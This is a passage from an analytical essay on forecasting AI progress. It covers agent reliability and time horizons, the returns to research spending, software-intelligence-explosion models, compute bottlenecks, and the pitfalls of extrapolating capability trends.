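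The safer conclusion is that the 80% horizon is several times shorter than the 50% horizon but has been growing at a similar rate. People who need 80% success on tasks of a given length therefore have to wait longer than people who accept 50%, and there is no sign so far that this delay is getting longer. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but it hasn't measured a 99% horizon because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

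Many uses of AI need something like 99% reliability, and estimates of the 99% horizon depend almost entirely on the choice of curve. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of 14 minutes, while Hamilton's curve with *κ* = 0.6 gives 50 seconds. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length METR's curve does, though both fit the data about equally well. Reliability could therefore be a much tighter bottleneck, or a milder one, than the 80% figures suggest.

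### Are agents becoming more consistent?

A direct test of reliability is to run an agent repeatedly on the same task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They ran each task five times, tried reworded instructions, faulty tools and changed data formats, and asked the agents how confident they were in their answers.

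Accuracy rose quickly over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Newer models estimated their average chance of success more accurately and broke fewer rules, but they were only modestly consistent between runs. On GAIA, they hadn't become noticeably better at telling which of their answers were wrong, and some of the newest were worse. That ability would be especially useful because a company could hand the doubtful cases to a person and let the agent finish the others.

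Flat consistency doesn't imply flat usefulness, because the measure is meant to be independent of accuracy. If an agent solves a task in a share *p* of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, while an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. A model that improves from 10% to 50% on a task becomes far more useful, but its consistency falls from 0.64 to 0. This scoring may partly explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a problem and so vary more between runs.

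The study used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and only 26 of the τ-bench tasks. It supports the claim that consistency has improved more slowly than average success. This result doesn't conflict with METR's finding that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, because an 80% horizon depends on average success across tasks. An agent can reach it by solving 80% of the tasks every time and never solving the rest, or by having an 80% chance of solving each task.

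Unreliability matters less when a person checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that people widely adopted coding assistants despite their errors because programmers review the code before using it. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably can be a good assistant but a poor replacement for a person.

### Buying reliability with tokens

Agents can gain some reliability by using more tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimates 80% time horizons for cybersecurity tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a system. AISI limits agents to 2.5 million tokens per task to compare models over time. Under this limit, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

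Two later models did well on the six tasks estimated at over eight hours, even with the limit. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon, because it needs some failures to estimate the task length at which success drops off.

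This is good evidence that the limit, and not only the models' abilities, caused failures. It is weaker evidence about long tasks in general, because it rests on six tasks, experts had been timed on few of them, and the longest would take an expert 12 hours. The tasks are also self-contained, and an agent can usually see whether its attack has worked, so it can easily use extra tokens to try again.

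AISI's harder tests, simulated attacks on small corporate networks, leave more room for failure. Mythos Preview completed one 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. If the steps were independent, those results would imply success rates of about 98.4% and 96.3% per step, so a gap of about two percentage points per step would be enough to double the overall success rate. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on these tests, 40 times the limit on the shorter tasks, and thinks a larger limit would probably still help.

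Retrying helps only with tasks that an agent sometimes solves. GPT-5 always solves about a third of two-hour tasks, always fails about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded about half the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate on one attempt would be about 50%. With unlimited attempts and a perfect way to recognise a correct answer, it would reach about 67%. Retries would not help with the third that it always fails, though a larger token budget for each attempt might.

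### Where more spending stops helping

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that takes spending into account. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it makes as much progress on a problem as a person with the same budget. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. The measure assumes that agents' returns to spending diminish faster than people's, as they did in two earlier benchmarks of AI research, where agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones.

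METR tested AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as little time as possible. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes since May 2024. From interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's review of their code, METR estimated that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 each, including the cost of experiments, and reran their claimed improvements to check them.

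The improvements that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 reported were noise. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8, the best of them, made the training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of these two models' ideas good enough to accept, but described the agents' changes as mostly "fiddling with knobs".

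The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If a 1% improvement took $1,000 of human work, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and if it took $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400. METR also thinks its setup wasted money on experiments, although fixing this probably wouldn't have increased the largest improvement the agents found. The starting point already included some improvements made by AI, which may have left less for the agents to find.

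The limit at high budgets looks different from the compounding errors that limit long tasks. Some of the agents' trouble was unreliability, as when they mistook noise for progress. But an agent that makes no mistakes can still run out of ideas, which is METR's explanation for why running an agent twice doesn't double the gain. If agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, a second run mostly searches for what the first already found. On this account, a lower error rate would let agents make the early gains on a smaller budget, but it wouldn't help them find the more general changes to the model's design that human contestants often find.

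## Do new unhobbling methods get harder to find?

Gains from unhobbling could slow, even if the supply of handicaps never ran out, if each handicap took more work to remove than the last. Some of this seems to have happened already. Chain-of-thought prompting cost almost nothing to try, DeepSeek's reasoning training cost around $1 million, and nobody has yet solved continual learning, despite much larger budgets. Three examples picked with hindsight are weak evidence of a trend, but economists have studied the same question in other industries.

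### Fishing out a pond

Researchers tend to try the easy ideas first, which leaves the harder ones for later. Economists call this "fishing out". But earlier ideas also help people find later ones. For example, developers could hardly have trained models to use long chains of thought before anyone knew that writing out the steps helped.

A model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 combines the two effects. If *A* is the efficiency of a technology and *L* is research effort, then

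yearly improvement in *A* = *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*).

Here *λ* measures how well effort adds up when many people work at once, and *β* measures how much harder progress gets as the technology improves. If *β* is 0, a team of fixed size improves the technology by the same percentage every year. If *β* is 0.5 and *λ* is 1, a technology that has become 100 times as efficient needs a team ten times as large to keep improving at the same percentage rate.

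*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) applies this model to AI. It cites a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, which found that steady growth in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. As the semiconductor industry shows, progress can stay on trend for decades while ideas get harder to find, as long as the industry keeps adding researchers.

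Steady AI progress doesn't show that unhobbling has stayed easy, because the inputs to research have been growing quickly. Total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Inputs can't grow this fast for long, which is why Aschenbrenner expected algorithmic progress to slow once the field had recruited most of the strongest technical people.

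### Drawing ideas at random

Search models explain more precisely why steady progress can require growing effort. They treat research as a series of random draws in which only the best counts. Suppose developers try many designs for an agent's memory and keep whichever helps most. In one version, a design's gain is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.6 OOMs. In the other, gains have no upper limit, but the chance of exceeding a given size halves with every 0.35 OOMs added to that size. The table gives the average gain from the best design found.

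| Designs tried | Best gain with a ceiling (OOMs) | Best gain without a ceiling (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.45 | 1.46 |
| 100 | 1.58 | 2.59 |
| 1,000 | 1.60 | 3.74 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 | 4.89 |

After ten designs, progress looks the same whether or not gains have a ceiling. If they do, the next 9,990 designs add almost nothing. If they don't, every tenfold increase in the total number of designs tried adds about 1.15 OOMs, so progress is steady only if that total grows exponentially. A team that tries ten designs a year gains 0.33 OOMs in the second year and 0.05 in the tenth, even though better designs always exist.

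Modeling research as random draws makes it look harder than it is, because researchers learn from failed attempts. New base models could also make more easy ideas available, which the recurring-source view relies on.

### What changes when AI does the research?

The usual measure of how fast ideas get harder to find is *r*, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the example without a ceiling, doubling the number of designs adds 0.35 OOMs, and one doubling of efficiency is 0.30 OOMs, so *r* is about 1.15.

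While people do the research, software improves at roughly *r* times the growth rate of research effort, with no threshold at *r* = 1. If effort doubles every year, software doubles yearly when *r* is 1 and grows by 62% a year when *r* is 0.7. If AI systems do all the research, effort depends on the software itself. Every doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, which speeds up the next doubling, but improvements also get harder to find, which slows it down.

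*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with a toy model that starts with one AI researcher writing one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. Each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in one case, and 1.5 times as many in the other. The fourth row below continues Eth and Davidson's pattern.

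| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (tripling) | Months | Papers needed (1.5 times) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the first, where *r* is about 0.6, the difficulty rises faster than the workforce grows, and progress fizzles out. In the second, which Eth and Davidson call a software intelligence explosion, *r* is about 1.7 and the workforce grows faster than the difficulty rises. The model then reaches infinite efficiency after eight months, though in reality physical limits would stop it earlier.

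Software progress can be fast even as it slows. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year, and progress then keeps slowing.

### Is *r* above one?

Eth and Davidson start from Epoch AI's estimates of *r* for several kinds of software. The central estimates are 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logical constraints. The range for image recognition alone is 0.8 to 2.4. They then raise the figure, perhaps twofold, because gains from methods such as fine-tuning and scaffolding multiply those from better training algorithms. They make a similar adjustment for new capabilities that efficiency measures miss. Their best guess for *r* is about 1 to 4.

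The first adjustment assumes that unhobbling will continue. Eth and Davidson support the adjustment with an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training improvements were worth a threefold increase in training computation each year, about as much as better training algorithms. If unhobbling is a finite stock, that contribution will end when the stock runs out. An *r* of 2, half of it from unhobbling, would then fall to 1, which is exactly the threshold. So a high estimate of *r* can't show that unhobbling will last, because the estimate already assumes that it will.

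In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill doubt that the data can support a confident estimate. They note that researchers often measure effort by counting published papers, though ideas cross between fields. Language models, for example, use residual connections, which owe a lot to work on computer vision. Counting only the staff and chips of AI companies leaves out academic research. Including it would probably raise *r*, because academic inputs have grown more slowly.

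Their alternative estimate uses OpenAI's growth. Computation grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. If computation counts for two-thirds of research effort and staff for one-third, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, and *r* is just below 1.

### The shortage of experiments

That estimate comes from a period when staff and computation grew together. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers multiplies while the stock of chips stays fixed. With a one-third weight on labour, doubling the researchers raises research effort by only 26%. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this cuts *r* to a third of its value, which puts all their estimates below 1.

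The bottleneck could be tighter still. Their calculation lets extra researchers always add something, but if researchers and experiments are strong complements, progress hits a maximum speed however many researchers there are. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out this objection with a formula that economists use for factories:

*Y* = (½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*).

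The speed of software progress (*Y*) depends on computation (*K*) and the work of AI researchers (*L*), each set to 1 at today's level. A negative *ρ* means that computation and research work are complements. If *L* grows without limit while *K* stays at 1, *Y* approaches (½)^(1/*ρ*). One estimate for American manufacturing corresponds to *ρ* = −0.4, which would cap software progress at about six times its current speed. At *ρ* = −0.2, the cap would be about 32 times the current speed.

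Forethought argues that estimates from manufacturing exaggerate the problem. Factories have never increased labour a thousandfold while holding machinery fixed, so nobody knows whether the formula holds that far out. AI researchers would get smarter as well as more numerous, and better algorithms would let them run more experiments on the same chips. Over the past decade, training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of experiments the world could run at close to the size of the largest models has fallen. Algorithmic progress didn't visibly slow, which counts against the sceptical reply that only experiments of that size matter.

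Forethought concludes that *ρ* is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which allows several OOMs of progress before the shortage matters much. It estimates a 10–40% chance of gaining at least five OOMs of effective compute within a year on fixed hardware. These numbers come largely from judgement. A commenter on another Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, complained that half the inputs to one of its main estimates were guesses by five AI company employees.

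This objection applies less to unhobbling than to pretraining, because researchers can test a prompt or a scaffold without training anything. Eth and Davidson lower their best guess for *r* to about 0.5–2 when hardware is fixed, and they expect a value near the top of that range if prompting and scaffolding can produce large gains. However, gains from scaffolds have shrunk on familiar coding tasks, and further reasoning training now takes substantial compute, so the methods that are easiest to test may not have the largest remaining gains.

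Fixed hardware would also slow unhobbling indirectly. Eth and Davidson suggest that researchers may have been picking the easy ideas at each new scale of computation. If so, they would run out of easy ideas sooner once scale stopped growing.

In practice, hardware would keep growing, partly because revenue from better AI would help pay for more of it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates this loop. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years when AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The simulation assumes full automation of software research, so it is not evidence that AI is close to achieving it.

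### How strong is the loop in 2026?

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether AI already improves itself fast enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Historically, the score has risen about 6.5 points with each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute. They assume that better software has the same effect and set *r* at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For progress to keep accelerating, a 6.5-point gain would also have to raise research effort 2.7-fold, or by about 15% per point.

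They then compare this threshold with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about 9% per point when compounded over 16 points. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though the loops appear to be strengthening.

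This conclusion depends on the inputs. The threefold yearly growth in software efficiency covers only pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate by Ho of tenfold growth when everything else is counted too, which presumably includes much of what unhobbling added. With that figure, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, which the 9% would exceed. But technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and even the upper figure is only about 4% per point, below both thresholds. The strength of the loop depends heavily on whether post-training gains continue and how far to trust engineers' reports of their own productivity.

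Other evidence shows that AI companies are rapidly increasing their own use of AI. A chart from OpenAI that Willison reproduced shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research computation used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. These figures measure effort, so they will be evidence of falling returns if software progress doesn't speed up to match.

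Tests of research ability are more informative, but the results are mixed. Anthropic compared research decisions by Claude with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. AI models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but rarely pass tests of complex debugging.

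Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in elicitation, which means getting more out of an existing model. AI may therefore speed up unhobbling before it speeds up the search for new architectures. But the speed-up could be brief. Suppose a system's running cost has two parts of 1 unit each, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times cheaper cuts the total from 2 to 1.1, but another tenfold improvement cuts it only to 1.01. Progress then stalls until somebody improves the other part.

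Adding more agents may not help much either. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that work becomes more repetitive as developers apply more agents and computation to a problem, so progress will be closer to linear than exponential. In METR's speedrun experiment, a second run mostly found what the first had found, which fits this argument. But Cunningham and Whitfill, in a note for METR (2026), considered several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data and experiments, and found none of the evidence overwhelming. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

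### Practising in the real world

Even if AI finds better training methods quickly, it may not get better at most jobs. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that models become good at what they can practise, and that AI companies lack the means to let them practise most things. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An AI that improved itself in a sealed data centre would get better at its own tests without necessarily getting better at the work those tests represent.

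Programming is unusual because the work itself is text, so the internet contains examples of it. For most other jobs, the internet holds descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. In his example, a model can write well about strategy for the game Dominion and still play it badly. Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples of the right kind.

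Reed sees two problems with using simulation as a substitute. First, someone has to check that the simulation rewards the right thing. He notes that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. Second, some of the information doesn't exist yet. Nobody knows whether customers will want a product until they can buy it, so even a perfect simulator would lack the data.

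Reed cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, which describes an engineer spending a week fixing a single failure observed in a leading model. If developers must find each weakness by watching a model fail at real work, the supply of handicaps could be endless, but the rate of removal could depend on how quickly businesses adopt AI. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly argues that the obstacles to deployment are structural and won't disappear just because model development speeds up.

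The weakest step is Reed's answer to continual learning. An AI that learned as quickly as a capable person would not need to practise every job in advance, because it could learn on the job. Reed replies that developers would need a varied set of real problems to find out which learning algorithm was best. But developers could test learning without data from every job. They could withhold a single subject from training, as in the general-relativity test proposed in reply to Ruthenis, and measure how quickly the model learns it, though success there might not carry over to negotiation or management.

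Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in narrow, easily checked skills is more likely in the near term than a broad one. But they allow that a system optimizing only for benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from few examples and updates its weights during use, and narrow progress could then quickly become broad.

Reed also doesn't distinguish between needing some contact with the world and needing a great deal. His example is Twilight Imperium, a 12-hour board game in which his careful plans fail within minutes of meeting real opponents. This is good evidence that planning alone isn't enough, but people learn such games in a handful of sessions. An AI that learned as efficiently would need far less deployment than the slow, industry-by-industry process he expects. Current models learn much less efficiently, so his argument applies better to them than to whatever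 might replace them.

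## What does each view imply for extrapolating capability trends?

Capability trends are based on the scores of finished models, so they include whatever unhobbling added in the years they cover. Extending a trend implicitly assumes that unhobbling will keep adding gains at the same rate.

### Counting the same gain twice

A forecast that extends the measured trend and then adds gains from future unhobbling counts unhobbling twice, because the trend already includes it. In the first year of the depletion model, computing power and ordinary algorithms add 1 OOM and unhobbling adds 1.60, so measured growth is 2.60 OOMs. Extending that rate and adding another 1.60 a year for future methods gives 4.20 OOMs a year, or 21 over five years. Even the refill model gives only 11.4 over the same period.

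Forecasters can add gains from unhobbling to a trend that doesn't already include them. Aschenbrenner's estimate of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year for algorithmic efficiency described more efficient pretraining, so he could add unhobbling separately. Ho's newer estimate for Epoch AI of tenfold yearly growth in software efficiency (80% range 2 to 50) already covers post-training, so adding a separate allowance for unhobbling would count reasoning training twice. Forecasters could reasonably add that allowance to the threefold estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use, which covers only pretraining.

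Forecasters make the same mistake when they add a single method's full expected gain to the trend. Suppose unhobbling has been adding 8 points a year to some capability index, and someone expects continual learning to add 10 points next year. If no other unhobbling gains arrive that year, the forecast should rise 2 points above the trend, because the trend already includes 8 points from unhobbling.

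### Two models that agree at first

The depletion and refill models predict the same growth in the first year. In the second year, total growth is 1.96 OOMs under depletion and 2.36 under refill, a difference of 0.40. By the fifth year, the figures are 1.21 and 2.08, a difference of 0.87. By the conversion that Cunningham and colleagues use, the second-year difference is about 6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for a single leading model, GPT-5.5 Pro, is also about 6 points wide, so one year of data would be weak evidence at best for either view.

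More years of data are of limited help, because a larger finite stock can produce gains similar to those from a stock that refills. The table compares the refill model with a stock of 10 OOMs that never refills and from which developers take 16% a year. The figures are illustrative, like those in both original models.

| Year | Unhobbling gain, refilling stock of 4 OOMs | Unhobbling gain, finite stock of 10 OOMs |
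|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 1.13 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 1.08 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 0.33 |

The two views give almost the same forecast for the next three years, which depends on how fast the yearly gain is falling now. A ten-year forecast also depends on whether the stock of gains refills.

### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two straight lines that meet at a break to the best index score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025. The best-fitting break was 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 points a year after it, nearly twice as fast. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times and the break from March 2023 to August 2024.

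That timing is a problem for anyone who credits the speedup to reasoning models, because OpenAI didn't release the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, until September 2024. Either something else sped up progress first, or the method got the date wrong, which could easily happen because it forces the two lines to meet and so can't represent a sudden jump. If scores jumped in September, its best fit would start the steeper climb some months early.

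A later analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to 1 September 2026, allows for a jump by fitting one line to record-setting models that reason and another to those that don't. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the other by 6. On the day o1-preview came out, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the other at about 132.6, a jump of 4.7 points, or nearly nine months of progress at the old rate.

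Extended backwards, the reasoning line crosses the other line in early February 2024. Any fit that rules out jumps would therefore show a September jump followed by faster progress as a break near the spring of 2024. The match is rough because the two analyses use different editions of the index, but it leaves little need to assume an unexplained earlier acceleration.

In a forecast, the jump raises the level once and gives no reason to expect another, while the steeper slope keeps adding points for as long as it lasts. In June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 set the last record in this data, the reasoning line was about 18 points above where the old line would have been. The jump explains about a quarter of that gap and the steeper slope the rest. This comparison assumes that non-reasoning models would have kept improving at their old rate after GPT-4.5 in February 2025, where the old line stops.

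Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether this pattern holds elsewhere. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress using data up to a given date, checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. For the index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, and the reasoning line was about two to three times steeper. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the analysis can't determine the current growth rate precisely.

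The fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at tasks of this kind. This may be what progress looks like where unhobbling has done little, though the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that showed acceleration consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A forecaster who applies their trend to law or management assumes that progress sped up there too.

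The index itself is also a problem, because the spacing of its scores comes from modelling assumptions. A straight line on this scale might be a curve on another. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't really the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The essay adds that the models influence which benchmarks people use, and it raises the 2024 acceleration as a case where this matters.

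### How fast do time horizons double?

METR's time horizons have an advantage here because they are measured in hours of human work, which have a meaning outside the test. But the growth rate depends heavily on the starting date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times for the 50% horizon, and the last column converts them into yearly growth.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
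|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The end date matters just as much. On METR's older task suite, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 91 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had one of 162 minutes on 19 November, a doubling every 263 days. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days later, and METR added its horizon of 289 minutes on 19 December, which cut the doubling time since o3 to 134 days. That cast doubt on any slowdown seen in the November figures, but Opus 4.5's horizon is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20.

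Statistical corrections matter less. In March 2026, METR fixed a modelling mistake that had affected its measurements. If a correction lowers the newest horizon by a fifth, a doubling time of 89 days, measured over two years, becomes about 93. Saturation is a more serious problem. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and since May METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. In the summer of 2026, its page gave no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. If the trend changed after the spring, this measure would be slow to show it.

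METR also explains why it doesn't fit its horizon data to a curve that rises quickly and then levels off, as the finite-stock view would predict. It has seen no sign of levelling off, and the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential. With only that part, small changes in the data lead to very different ceilings. This is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from horizon data, but it isn't evidence for or against the existence of one.

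### A burst or a new rate?

*METR Time Horizons Now 10x/Year*, an essay written after METR's January update, estimates that time horizons are growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 110 days, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. It treats this speed as a burst and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. This applies the convergence argument about reasoning training to time horizons.

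The index provides a partial check, because a fading burst should show smaller gains in its later months. The record rose from 136.6 with o1-mini in September 2024 to 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025, or 14.8 points a year. It then rose to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 14.9 points a year. In the depletion model, total growth falls by a quarter between the first and second years, which would have lowered the rate to about 11 instead of leaving it nearly unchanged.

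This counts against a small stock that developers are using up quickly, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Developers greatly increased their spending on reasoning training throughout the period, and rising spending can hide a shrinking stock by bringing gains forward. The burst explanation also predicts that the slowdown comes after reinforcement learning has caught up with pretraining, which probably happened at the leading companies between mid-2025 and 2026. Only the last few data points could show that slowdown, and each is uncertain by about 3 points either way.

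An earlier extrapolation would have erred in the opposite direction. OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes in December 2024, and applying METR's published doubling time of seven months would have given about 7 hours by the end of 2026. By May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Using the long-run average avoided overreacting to a recent burst, but it also made the forecast too low by more than half with seven months still to go.

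### Starting from the obstacles

*AI 2027* uses both trend extrapolation and the gaps method. In the gaps method, a forecaster picks a goal, such as an AI that can do a software engineer's whole job, lists what current models still lack, and estimates how long each gap will take to close.

The forecast depends on whether developers can close the gaps in parallel. Suppose that closing the memory gap takes 12 months, reliability 9 and judgement 15 (invented figures). Developers would reach the goal in 36 months if they had to close the gaps one after another, and in 15 if they could work on all three at once. On the recurring-source view, closing one gap can expose another. If each new gap takes, on average, half as long to close as the one before it, the one-after-another estimate becomes 36 + 18 + 9 + …, or 72 months.

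The recurring-source view therefore supports extending a capability trend, because fixing newly exposed handicaps brings further gains, but it also increases the estimated distance to a fixed goal, because those handicaps are extra obstacles. A model can improve quickly for many years and still have a long way to go, so these effects are compatible. However, a person who believes that handicaps keep appearing can't consistently apply that belief only where it shortens the forecast. The gaps method gives an earlier date under the finite-stock view, which treats the list of gaps as complete, provided that each gap is easy to fix.

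Ege Erdil, who has written for Epoch AI, doubts that condition. He argues that AI still lacks many abilities and that each will take a large increase in computing power to unlock. If he is right, most of the gaps are missing abilities rather than handicaps, so forecasting when they close mainly means forecasting computing power. Reasoning training is a difficult case for his argument because it probably added less than 20% to the computation that went into the first reasoning models. He could answer that it worked only because developers had already trained such large base models, as the recurring-source view also holds.

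### When computing power slows

If the remaining abilities do depend on computing power, its growth over the next decade will determine how quickly they arrive. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, estimates how long the current growth can last. He compares the system of about 24,000 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with one of 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips due in 2026, and finds 160 times more computing power in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. Most of that growth comes from higher spending. The best systems cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and should cost $22–28 billion in 2026. At the same pace, they would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He thinks the 2028 figure is borderline plausible, but the 2030 figure is not unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

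Once spending stops rising, training computation grows only through better chips, which improve by about 1.4-fold a year for the same money. Training computation would grow about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until about 2050. To put Erdil's argument into numbers, suppose that each missing ability needs ten times as much training computation as the one before (again an invented figure). Developers would then unlock about three abilities between 2022 and 2028, but each one after that would take nearly seven years.

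Nesov also expects text to run short. He estimates that efficiently training a model of a common modern design on a $140 billion system would take about 1,400 trillion tokens. That would mean repeating a collection of 100 trillion tokens 14 times, and he doubts that so much repetition would work well. Like Yue and colleagues, he suspects that the base model limits what reasoning training can achieve.

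The slowdown in computing power would lower projected growth under both views of unhobbling. Suppose computing power and algorithms each add 0.5 OOMs a year now, and growth in computing power drops to 1.4-fold, or 0.15 OOMs, a year. Progress from the two combined then falls from 1 OOM a year to 0.65. In the refill model, unhobbling eventually settles at the same 0.65, for total growth of 1.3 OOMs a year, down from 2. If the stock is finite and developers have used it up, total growth is 0.65. Even the recurring-source view therefore doesn't support extending the current trend unchanged into the 2030s, because unhobbling gains eventually slow along with other progress.

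The timing of the slowdown is disputed. One reply to Nesov points out that progress lags behind computing power, because developers need time to learn to use bigger systems and can keep finding better algorithms on the hardware they have, and puts a visible slowdown at around 2031 or 2032. Another suggests that chip makers would cut their large profit margins if demand weakened. Nesov answers that this could lower total costs only once, by perhaps 60% at most, and would save less than three of the 22 years.

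### Counting the drivers separately

A more optimistic approach in 2025 was to list the drivers of AI progress and estimate how far each could go. The usual four are larger base models, reasoning training, longer thinking and better scaffolds. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so effective compute was growing about twelvefold a year. At that rate, a model in 2028 would have roughly 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4. Spending on reasoning training had room to grow from about $1 million, the cost for DeepSeek-R1, to $1 billion. Each driver seemed able to continue until at least 2028, and new ones had been appearing every year or two.

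This explains well why progress didn't stall in 2025, but it makes the total gain easy to overstate. Longer thinking became useful largely because of reasoning training, and training may also have replaced some of what scaffolds used to do, so a forecaster who adds up the full gain from each driver counts some of the progress twice.

The recurring-source view can be expressed as an expected rate of new drivers of progress, but that estimate rests on only a handful of cases. If new drivers arrive at random, once every 18 months on average, there is about a one-in-seven chance that three years pass without one. A forecast should allow for such a gap even if its author is confident about the average.

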